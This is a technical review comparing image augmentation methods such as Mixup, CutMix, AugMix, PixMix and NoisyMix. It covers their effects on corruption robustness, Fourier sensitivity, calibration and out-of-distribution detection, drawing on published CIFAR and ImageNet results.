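IPMix and NoisyMix perform best, but the evidence doesn't show which of the two is better. IPMix has the lower error on CIFAR-10-C and NoisyMix on CIFAR-100-C, and the differences are small enough that training details could explain them. Rank alone on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, doesn't show which is better either, because the leaderboard lists networks of different designs, and a larger network can rank higher with the same augmentation.

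IPMix and NoisyMix are about equally far ahead of AugMix on ImageNet as well. IPMix's lead of 5.5 points of mCE is roughly 4 percentage points of error, the same as NoisyMix's lead on ImageNet-C. On renditions, IPMix leads AugMix by 4.4 points and NoisyMix leads it by 4.7. IPMix achieves this without a consistency loss in its published algorithm. NoisyMix trains on noise, which gives it an advantage when the test set includes noise.

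## Why some mixing methods raise clean accuracy but not corruption robustness

AugMix and its extensions are about as accurate as CutMix on clean images but make far fewer mistakes on corrupted ones. One well-supported reason is that their training images resemble some of the test corruptions. Another is that these methods make a network less sensitive to fine patterns, which noise and blur easily change. CutMix may lack both benefits because a pasted patch keeps its fine detail, but this is still a hypothesis.

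### The methods side by side on CIFAR

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four network designs with each method, keeping the number of epochs the same across methods for each design. The figures are averages over the four.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | Points added by corruption | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.4 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 55.6 |
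| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 56.1 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 18.3 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 55.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 38.3 |

Clean error varies by half a point across the methods, and CIFAR-10-C error varies by nearly 18. Better clean accuracy can't help much here because at least 23.6 of the baseline's 29.0 points of CIFAR-10-C error come from images that it classifies correctly in their clean form. Removing every clean mistake would lower the corrupted error by at most 5.4 points, unless the method also made the network more robust.

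The pattern in the averages mostly holds for the individual networks. On CIFAR-10-C, CutMix had a higher error than the baseline on all four networks, by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and Cutout had a higher error on three. Mixup had a lower error on all four, by 4.6 to 6.2 points, as did AugMix, by 15.7 to 18.0. The methods rank similarly when tested on small changes between video frames. The predicted class changed in 1.6% of frame pairs with AugMix, 3.6% with Mixup, 4.3% with the baseline, 4.9% with Cutout and 5.2% with CutMix.

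### ImageNet corruptions and renditions

The PixMix paper by Hendrycks and colleagues covers the same methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. AugMix appears here without its consistency loss.

| Method | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-C̄ error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
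| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 66.5 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 60.1 |

All five methods lowered clean error by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Cutout lowered mCE by 1.3, which is roughly one percentage point of error, so it helped no more on corrupted images than on clean ones. CutMix lowered mCE by only 0.4.

On ImageNet-C, Mixup was much closer to AugMix than on CIFAR, and most of the remaining gap in mCE came from blur. The average corruption error on the four blur corruptions was 80 for Mixup and 76 for AugMix. On the other eleven corruptions, it was 70.0 for Mixup and 69.2 for AugMix. On ImageNet-C̄, Mixup had the lower error on eight of the ten corruptions.

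CutMix's small gain on ImageNet-C̄ comes mostly from one corruption, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. CutMix lowered the error on it from 55% to 47%, and Cutout lowered it to 49%. On the other nine corruptions, the average error was 61.7% for the baseline, 61.3% for Cutout and 61.1% for CutMix. Both methods remove rectangles from training images, which seems to help with the one corruption that does something similar. The same breakdown isn't available for CutMix on ImageNet-C, because its row in the PixMix paper repeats the baseline's figures.

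On renditions, CutMix raised the error by 2.7 points. That is too large to be sampling error with 30,000 test images, although another training run might give a somewhat different figure. CutMix also lowered accuracy on sketches by about four points in the PACS tests of Zhou and colleagues. This may be because CutMix often requires a network to recognize an object from a fragment, where the full outline is missing but the texture may be enough. A network that relies on texture would have trouble with sketches, which keep only the outline. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

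Erichson and colleagues compared ten ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for the NoisyMix paper. They concluded that CutMix improves ordinary test accuracy but does little for corruption robustness, and they found AugMix more robust than Mixup.

### Measuring how closely augmentations resemble corruptions

To compare AugMix's images with the test corruptions, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer, $\hat f$, of a network trained only on crops and flips. An image operation $t$ has a feature vector that records how it changes this layer's output on average:

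$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two operations are similar if their vectors are close, even if their code has nothing in common. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the method's augmentations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption.

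The minimum distance matters because the average of a varied method's augmentations can be far from every corruption. Suppose a corruption has the vector (4, 0) and a method's augmentations have the vectors (4, 1), (−4, 1), (0, 3) and (0, −5). Their average is (0, 0), which is 4 away from the corruption, but the closest augmentation is only 1 away.

Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment why the closest sample is a better predictor than the average. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but test error stayed low until almost no noisy images remained.

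Across the 512 subsets of AugMix's operations, minimal sample distance correlated well with error on most corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the original photographs already vary a lot in brightness.

Larger subsets of operations tend to come closer to every corruption, so the correlation between closeness and lower error could partly reflect the benefit of variety. But adding many dissimilar operations slightly raised error, while adding a few similar ones lowered it by much more. Variety seems to help mainly by making it more likely that some training images resemble the corruption.

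### Why overlaid copies act like blur

Motion blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours along a line. Averaging shifted copies of a photograph has almost the same effect. If a row of pixels is black except for one pixel of brightness 90, averaging the row with copies shifted by one and two pixels produces three pixels of brightness 30, exactly as a three-pixel horizontal blur would. AugMix uses random weights and larger shifts, so the match is less exact, but the smearing is similar.

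This helps explain why AugMix does better than Mixup on blur. Mixup also averages images, but it uses two unrelated photographs, so their edges don't combine to look like a smeared version of one object.

Mixup's largest gains over the baseline on ImageNet-C were 11 points on contrast and 10 on frost. A Mixup image has reduced contrast and shows a second picture faintly over the first, much as a frosted photograph shows ice over the scene. The resemblance is plausible, but Mintun and colleagues didn't measure it. They excluded Mixup because its mixed labels make it harder to isolate the effect of the images.

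### How the gains shrink on unfamiliar corruptions

If a method's gain depends on how closely its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this with ImageNet-C̄, Mintun and colleagues chose ten corruptions from 30 candidates, keeping those furthest from the ImageNet-C corruptions in feature space. They also matched difficulty, so that a baseline network has about the same error on both benchmarks. They selected the corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

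The figures are percentage-point reductions in error from the baseline. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image. AugMix is again used without its consistency loss.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
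| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | – | – |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | – | – |

Every gain shrank on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth. This is probably because AugMix produces a wider range of training images, so some of them are more likely to resemble a new corruption.

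Even the average over ten new corruptions depends heavily on which ones are included. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have almost the same error as the baseline, 57.4%, and AugMix's would be about three points lower, at 54.3%.

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples. By this analogy, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, which researchers have reused for years while developing new methods. Using a separate set of corruptions for the final test would guard against overfitting to those 15.

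Resemblance between augmented images and test corruptions doesn't explain every result. Stylized ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain when tested on ImageNet-C̄, though photographs redrawn as paintings don't look much like any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized ImageNet helps mainly with fine-patterned corruptions, which are less common in ImageNet-C̄.

Mixup's gain held up better in the PixMix paper's CIFAR tests. On CIFAR-10, Mixup lowered error by 5.4 points on the original corruptions and 4.3 on the new ones. On CIFAR-100, it lowered error by 2.0 and 2.2 points. CutMix raised error by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it by 2.4 on the new corruptions, so whether CutMix improves robustness can depend on the benchmark.

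### Fourier sensitivity

Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Low frequencies form broad changes in brightness, while high frequencies form fine detail. A Fourier sensitivity map shows which waves disrupt a classifier. For each frequency pair $(i,j)$, one adds the corresponding wave $U_{ij}$ to every test image and records the error:

$$E(i,j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_k+\varepsilon\,U_{ij})\neq y_k\big]$$

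Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, ε sets the strength of the wave, and the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, so the map has 1,024 cells, with low frequencies in the centre.

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues drew these maps for three Wide ResNets. The Cutout network had much the same weakness at high frequencies as the baseline. The AugMix network was as robust as the baseline at low frequencies and far more robust at medium and high ones.

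Overlaid copies offer a possible explanation. If we average an image of width $N$ with a copy of itself shifted sideways by $s$ pixels, a horizontal wave with $k$ cycles across the image keeps this share of its strength:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k s}{N}\right|$$

With $N=32$ and a shift of one pixel, a wave with one cycle keeps 99.5% of its strength, while a wave with 16 cycles, which alternates between light and dark at every pixel, disappears. A network that has to classify such images can't depend on the finest detail. In this case, the frequency explanation and the resemblance to blur describe the same effect.

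The AugMix paper has no maps for Mixup or CutMix, but two of the ImageNet-C̄ corruptions consist of waves, so they can partly substitute for the missing maps. The errors below come from the PixMix paper.

| Method | Waves of a single frequency (%) | Concentric waves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 86 |
| Cutout | 80 | 85 |
| CutMix | 80 | 85 |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 76 | 83 |
| Mixup | 72 | 80 |
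| PixMix | 47 | 48 |

CutMix and Cutout left the network as sensitive to waves as ordinary training did. Mixup reduced this sensitivity moderately, in line with its moderate gains on other corruptions. PixMix reduced it much more, but that is weaker evidence of general robustness because the fractals and feature visualizations it mixes into training images also contain wavy patterns.

Lower sensitivity to fine patterns isn't enough for corruption robustness, because fog and low contrast mostly change an image's broad patterns. Adversarial training trains a network on small worst-case changes to each image. Erichson and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved robustness at high frequencies but reduced it at low ones. In the PixMix paper, one adversarially trained network had an mCE of 92.6, compared with the baseline's 78.2, although part of that increase comes from its much higher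 clean error of 45.5%.

### Does CutMix leave local texture intact?

Mixup blends two photographs in every neighbourhood of the image. When CutMix pastes a 112×112 box into a 224×224 picture, about 98% of all 3×3 neighbourhoods still come entirely from one photograph, and only those along the edge of the box contain pixels from both. A network can therefore recognize both parts of a CutMix image from their ordinary fine texture, and training does not discourage it from relying on that texture. This does not hurt accuracy on clean test images, where the texture is still present, but noise or blur removes it.

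Several results fit this hypothesis. CutMix did not reduce sensitivity to waves, and it raised error on renditions, where texture is an unreliable cue. In CIFAR-10 tests by Lim and colleagues, white noise also hurt CutMix models much more than the baseline.

What fills the patch also matters. Patch Uniform, a relative of Cutout tested in the AugMix paper, adds uniform random noise to patches of the image. It raised ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 24.5% but lowered mCE from 80.6 to 74.3. Corruption error fell by 12 points on the three noise types, which the patches resemble, and by an average of 5 points on the other twelve corruptions. Disturbing the texture inside a patch therefore seems to bring a robustness benefit that removing or replacing the patch doesn't.

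But FMix is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its irregular masks also leave regions of both photographs intact, yet it was clearly more accurate than CutMix on CIFAR-100-C in the comparison by Qin and colleagues. If intact texture were the whole problem, FMix should have done about as badly. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would keep CutMix's boxes and labels and change only the fine detail inside the patches.

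CutMix also doesn't necessarily undo the robustness another method provides. When Hendrycks and colleagues added it to PixMix on CIFAR-100, clean error fell from 20.3% to 19.9%. Error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 30.5% to 30.9%, while error on the less familiar corruptions fell from 36.7% to 35.5%.

### Separating the methods from their training

The comparisons so far also differ in how the networks were trained, which could account for some of the gaps.

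- **Weight decay.** Both CIFAR comparisons used a weaker weight decay for Mixup than for the other methods, 0.0001 instead of 0.0005.
- **Training length.** AugMix had 180 epochs on ImageNet in its own paper, and the baseline may have had fewer. This doesn't affect the CIFAR comparison.
- **Pretraining.** The PixMix paper fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs. The baseline's clean error is the same as that of the standard pretrained network, so it may not have had the extra training.
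- **Consistency loss.** The CIFAR averages for AugMix include this loss, while the ImageNet results in the PixMix paper don't.

The consistency loss can't explain AugMix's large lead on CIFAR-10-C, because a Wide ResNet trained with AugMix but without the loss still had only 13.1% error, compared with 22.3% for Mixup and 27.1% for CutMix. On ImageNet, however, AugMix may not have a clear lead over Mixup without the loss.

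The 2026 paper *Suppress and Diversify* provides a more even comparison. It is mainly about a different robustness technique, but it also includes ordinary ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Its ImageNet-C̄ figures are also divided by AlexNet's errors, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above. ImageNet-3DCC contains 12 corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout.

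| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C̄ mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Label smoothing | 23.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| CutMix | 23.1 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Mixup | 23.3 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| AugMix | 23.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 23.3 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |

CutMix had the lowest clean error in the table but the highest mCE on ImageNet-C, even though all the methods used the same training setup. Soft labels can't explain Mixup's better robustness to corruptions, because CutMix also uses them and label smoothing alone lowered mCE by only 1.5 points.

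Mixup beat AugMix on all three sets of corruptions, but this doesn't settle which is better. The AugMix runs used PyTorch's standard module and may have omitted the consistency loss, which isn't mentioned. If they kept the module's default brightness and contrast operations, AugMix had an advantage on ImageNet-C, which includes brightness and contrast corruptions.

The mixing was also mild. With α = 0.1 for both Mixup and CutMix, about three quarters of λ draws give one image a weight of at least 95%. CutMix might behave differently at its usual α of 1, though it did no better at corruption robustness in the earlier comparisons. Even this mild Mixup lowered mCE by 5 points, which fits the finding that a small share of suitable training images can be enough.

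TrivialAugment applies a single random operation to each image without any blending, yet it had the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C. Its operations include changes in brightness and contrast, so they probably overlap with some of the benchmark's corruptions. On ImageNet-C̄, it did worse than both Mixup and AugMix.

The full training recipe can matter as much as the mixing method. *Suppress and Diversify* also reports a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix, TrivialAugment, label smoothing and several other changes. Its mCE was 66.5, about ten points below the 90-epoch baseline and close to PixMix's 65.8. The same recipe hardly changed the mCE of the small MobileNetV2 (86.2 to 86.1), although it improved the network's ImageNet-C̄ score from 86.4 to 82.0. The mCE from such a recipe therefore can't be credited to any one ingredient, and the result for one network may not carry over to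 another.

### Transformers and pretrained networks

Transformers with similar clean accuracy can also differ widely in corruption robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* trained several small networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet. MobileViT-S, which combines convolutions with attention, had 85.4% clean accuracy and an mCE of 88.8. ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, had 84.5% clean accuracy and an mCE of 76.2. ViT-Tiny used the DeiT recipe, which includes Mixup and CutMix, while MobileViT-S used the recipe from its own paper. The 12.6-point gap in mCE could come from the design, the augmentation or both.

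Larger pretraining datasets may provide robustness that carries over better to unfamiliar corruptions. In a 2021 test by Mintun and colleagues, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on weakly labelled images had 38.1% error on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄. The best augmented ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, was nearly as good on ImageNet-C, at 41.0%, but had 48.3% error on ImageNet-C̄. The ResNeXt is also a much larger network, so its advantage can't be attributed to pretraining alone. A small vision transformer in the same test had 44.5% error on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C̄, whereas every augmentation method did worse on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C.

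## Effects on calibration and out-of-distribution detection

Mixup usually makes a network less confident. This improves calibration on corrupted images, where ordinary networks are overconfident, but can worsen it on clean images, where confidence may already match accuracy. AugMix and PixMix lowered calibration error on both kinds of image. Mixup worsened out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in every AUROC comparison covered here, while PixMix improved it. The results for CutMix conflict.

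### The first evidence for Mixup

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how Mixup affects calibration. They trained VGG and ResNet networks on four small image datasets and compared confidence with accuracy. Without Mixup, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 was underconfident at first, then became overconfident as its accuracy levelled off and its confidence kept rising. With Mixup, its confidence stayed much closer to its accuracy throughout training.

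The expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest when α was between 0.2 and 0.4. Larger values kept reducing overconfidence but made the networks underconfident, so the ECE rose again.

Mixup's calibration benefit depended on mixing the labels. It disappeared when Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend only the label of its stronger image, probably because one-hot labels put no limit on confidence. Label smoothing also improved calibration, though generally by less than Mixup. On ImageNet, Mixup beat label smoothing with a ResNeXt-101 but not with a ResNet-50.

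### When lower confidence helps

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that the benefit depends on the number of parameters $p$ relative to the number of training examples $n$. Their simplest model has two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and draws each input from a Gaussian centred on $y\,\theta^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The classifier estimates $\theta^*$ by averaging the training data, and its probability for class 1 is

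$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_i x_i y_i,\qquad P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

The probability would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. But the estimate also contains noise, which makes it too long and the predictions too extreme. For large $n$ and $p$, the correct log-odds are approximately the classifier's log-odds multiplied by

$$r=\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2+\sigma^2p/n}$$

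Mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$, and therefore the log-odds, by about $1-2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]$. At α = 1, this factor is two thirds.

Suppose $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ and σ are both 1. With as many parameters as examples, $r$ is one half, so when the classifier gives an input an 88% probability of belonging to class 1, the true probability is 73%. Mixup lowers the classifier's probability to 79%, which is closer to 73%. With very few parameters per example, $r$ is almost 1 and the original 88% is right, so Mixup's 79% is too low.

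Likewise, the theorems show that some choice of the Beta distribution lowers the ECE when $p/n$ is large enough, but that Mixup raises it when $p/n$ is close to zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mixup also reduced the ECE most in the wider and deeper fully connected networks. However, the theorem for large $p/n$ guarantees only that some strength of mixing helps, so a particular α can still lower confidence too far.

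### Clean and corrupted images

That seems to have happened in the AugMix paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, where Mixup more than doubled the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 and halved it on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the AugMix paper's four networks, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from a Wide ResNet in the PixMix paper, where AugMix lacks its consistency loss.

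| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.7 | 23.0 | 14.6 | 31.2 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 | 11.4 | 31.1 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 29.3 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| PixMix | – | – | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Mixup had the same two effects on all four CIFAR-10 networks. One simple explanation is Mixup's soft labels. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), which studies the geometry of networks trained with Mixup, describes λ as a gauge of the network's confidence, because training pushes the predicted probabilities towards λ and 1 − λ.

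Suppose an ordinary network has 97% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean images, and 90% confidence and 71% accuracy on corrupted ones. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 2 and 19 points. If Mixup lowers confidence by 15 points everywhere without changing accuracy, confidence falls to 82% on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones. This worsens calibration on clean images, where the gap grows to 13 points, but improves it on corrupted ones, where the gap shrinks to 4 points.

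Results from Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, confirm that Mixup networks are underconfident on clean images, which the table can't show because an RMS error has no sign. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Mixup at α = 1 and got 95.6% clean accuracy with an ECE of 14.0%, compared with 3.3% for the baseline. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add at most the error rate, 4.4 points, to the ECE. At least 9.6 of the 14.0 points must therefore come from underconfidence.

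Milder mixing, with α = 0.2, avoided the problem. The ECE was 2.5% on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3% for the baseline, and 10.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 17.6%. This fits the low values of α that Thulasidasan and colleagues recommend.

Results on CIFAR-100 are less consistent. In the PixMix paper, the baseline was poorly calibrated even on clean images, and Mixup improved it, as the explanation predicts. But Hu and colleagues found that Mixup at α = 1 raised the clean ECE on CIFAR-100 from 10.1% to 15.0%, while α = 0.2 lowered it to 3.5%. Mixup can therefore overcorrect even when the original network is poorly calibrated.

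The CutMix results show that soft labels don't fully explain improvements in calibration. CutMix also mixes labels, but it lowered calibration error only slightly on clean CIFAR-10 and had little effect on corrupted images. One possible reason, which none of these papers tests, is that a CutMix image has visible edges, so the network can learn to lower its confidence only when it detects a pasted box. A Mixup blend with a faint second picture looks more like an ordinary photograph.

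### Better calibration through fewer mistakes

AugMix and PixMix keep one-hot labels, so they must improve calibration in another way, most obviously by raising accuracy. If a network always has 95% confidence, raising its accuracy on corrupted images from 71% to 87.5% cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy from 24 points to 7.5. AugMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by a similar amount, and calibration error fell from 23.0% to 8.5%.

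A more accurate method can still be less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix made far fewer mistakes than Mixup, but Mixup had the lower calibration error. Someone who needs correct predictions would prefer AugMix there, though Mixup might be the better choice for knowing which predictions to distrust.

In PixMix, the outside pictures matter more for calibration than for accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues report a calibration error of 8.1% on CIFAR-100-C for the full method. It rose to 15.5% when they blended the training photograph only with altered copies of itself, and fell to 6.0% when they blended it only with outside pictures. Corruption error differed by at most four points across the three versions.

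Calibration error also depended heavily on the choice of pictures. It was 8.7% with the curated fractals alone, 12.0% with black-and-white fractals, 12.9% with natural photographs and 15.8% with computer-generated squares. Adding CutMix to the full method lowered the error from 8.1% to 6.0% on CIFAR-100-C and from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean images, although CutMix alone had barely helped on corrupted images.

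### ImageNet and the unexplained results on renditions

The PixMix paper also measured RMS calibration error for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C̄ (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Cutout | 3.8 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AugMix | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
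| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

Mixup again improved calibration on corrupted images but hardly changed it on clean ones. PixMix had the lowest calibration error on every test set. Its advantage was largest on ImageNet-C̄, where some corruptions resemble the pictures it mixes in.

Mixup and CutMix both more than doubled the baseline's calibration error on the renditions in ImageNet-R, while Cutout, AugMix and PixMix all lowered it. The error rates of Mixup and CutMix on these images were close to the baseline's, so their higher calibration error can't be due to a large drop in accuracy.

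The three calibration figures in the supplement (19.7%, 44.6% and 43.5%) are copied from the main paper, so they can't rule out a mistake in the original measurement. The paper also doesn't state whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, and with error rates this high, either is possible. Repeating the test and reporting average confidence alongside accuracy would settle both questions.

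### Combining Mixup with ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. Its confidence can never be higher than the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_k^{(m)}\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks and $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ assigns to class $k$. The two sides are equal only if some class is a top choice for every network. Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than their members. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both help calibration when the members are overconfident, but they make an ensemble of underconfident members even more underconfident.

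Mixup and ensembling can each improve calibration in some settings but worsen it when combined. As a hypothetical example, if ordinary networks have 98% confidence and 94% accuracy, and their ensemble has 96% and 95%, ensembling shrinks the gap from 4 points to 1. But if networks trained with Mixup have 80% confidence and 94% accuracy, and their ensemble has 77% and 95%, the gap grows from 14 points to 18. The risk is greatest on clean images with strong mixing. On corrupted images, Mixup networks may still be overconfident enough to benefit from ensembling.

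AugMix doesn't soften the labels, so it doesn't necessarily have the same problem. In the AugMix paper's ImageNet-C tests, calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed nearly constant as the corruptions became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes.

### Temperature scaling and RegMixup

A simple way to correct confidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a constant $T$, chosen on held-out images, before turning them into probabilities:

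$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and setting it below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class. A $T$ below 1 could in principle correct a Mixup network that is uniformly underconfident. But *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites evidence that Mixup's calibration can get worse after temperature scaling, and that scaling can change which method ranks best. A method's advantage before scaling is therefore a poor basis for choosing it if you plan to use temperature scaling.

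RegMixup changes the training instead. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* describes it as using Mixup as a regularization term, with stronger blending of every pair. In general form, such a loss is

$$L=\ell(f(x),y)+\eta\,\ell(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)$$

where $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ is a Mixup blend and η sets its weight. Standard Mixup trains only on blends, although some are nearly pure images. With the added first term, the network also trains on every original image with its full label. This should reduce underconfidence on clean images. Stronger blends might help too, since they look less like ordinary photographs and the network can more easily treat them differently.

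### DRO-Augment

Hu and colleagues propose DRO-Augment to correct the calibration of strongly mixed networks. It starts from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Finding that distribution is hard, so DRO-Augment approximates it with a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with the input:

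$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\left(\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_x\ell_i\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on blended example $i$, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ depends on the measure of distance between distributions. Computing the gradients increases the compute needed for training.

The table shows accuracy and ECE on corrupted images for a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C ECE (%) |
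|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.45 | 17.56 | 49.40 | 27.01 |
| Mixup | 79.25 | 12.44 | 53.29 | 11.64 |
| Mixup with DRO | 80.75 | 7.25 | 54.24 | 9.80 |
| NoisyMix | 91.47 | 20.76 | 71.60 | 21.88 |
| NoisyMix with DRO | 91.72 | 7.77 | 71.46 | 12.95 |

NoisyMix shows what Hu and colleagues call a trade-off between corruption robustness and calibration. It was by far the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C, but its ECE was higher than the baseline's. Since it misclassified only 8.5% of the images, at least 12 points of that ECE must come from underconfidence. Adding the DRO penalty removed most of the miscalibration and hardly changed accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the ECE from 20.2% to 8.5%, which was still above the baseline's 3.3%.

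The trade-off looks avoidable on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Reducing α from 1 to 0.2 lowered NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 21.2% to 4.2%, below DRO's ECE at α = 1, and accuracy stayed at about 91.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change lowered the ECE from 21.7% to 4.1% but also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

DRO was also less useful with mild mixing. At α = 0.2, it improved the ECE on clean images for both Mixup and NoisyMix, but on corrupted images it made the ECE worse in three of four cases. Perhaps the penalty raises confidence, which would help only an underconfident network.

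Changing ρ by a factor of 50 made little difference to the results, which is surprising if the penalty causes the improvement. Hu and colleagues also used a single random seed. They ran NoisyMix with DRO at α = 1 and the same ρ in two experiments on different hardware, and its ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.6% in one and 10.7% in the other. The 13-point improvement in the table is much larger than that difference, but many of the smaller ones aren't.

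Hu and colleagues also propose a corrected CIFAR-C. In the original, some corruptions are much harder than others at the same severity level, and accuracy differs by over 40 points in extreme cases. The lowest level is often too easy, because ordinary networks already reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

The new version adjusts each corruption until a ResNet's accuracy is close to a target. The targets run from about 85% at the first level to 50% at the fifth for CIFAR-10, and from 60% to 20% for CIFAR-100. At the fifth level on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy ranges from 47% on defocus blur to 55% on snow. ResNet-101 matches the target less closely, ranging from 39% to 54%. Hu and colleagues report results on the new test sets only for ordinary ResNets, so all of DRO-Augment's results come from the original ones.

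### Out-of-distribution detection with CIFAR-100 networks

The CutMix and PixMix papers disagree about how mixing affects OOD detection. The CutMix paper reports an average AUROC of 87.3% for the baseline, 49.3% for Mixup and 94.4% for CutMix, while the PixMix paper reports 77.7%, 71.7% and 74.4%. Mixup is below the baseline in both papers, by 38 points in the first and 6 in the second, but CutMix beats the baseline only in the first.

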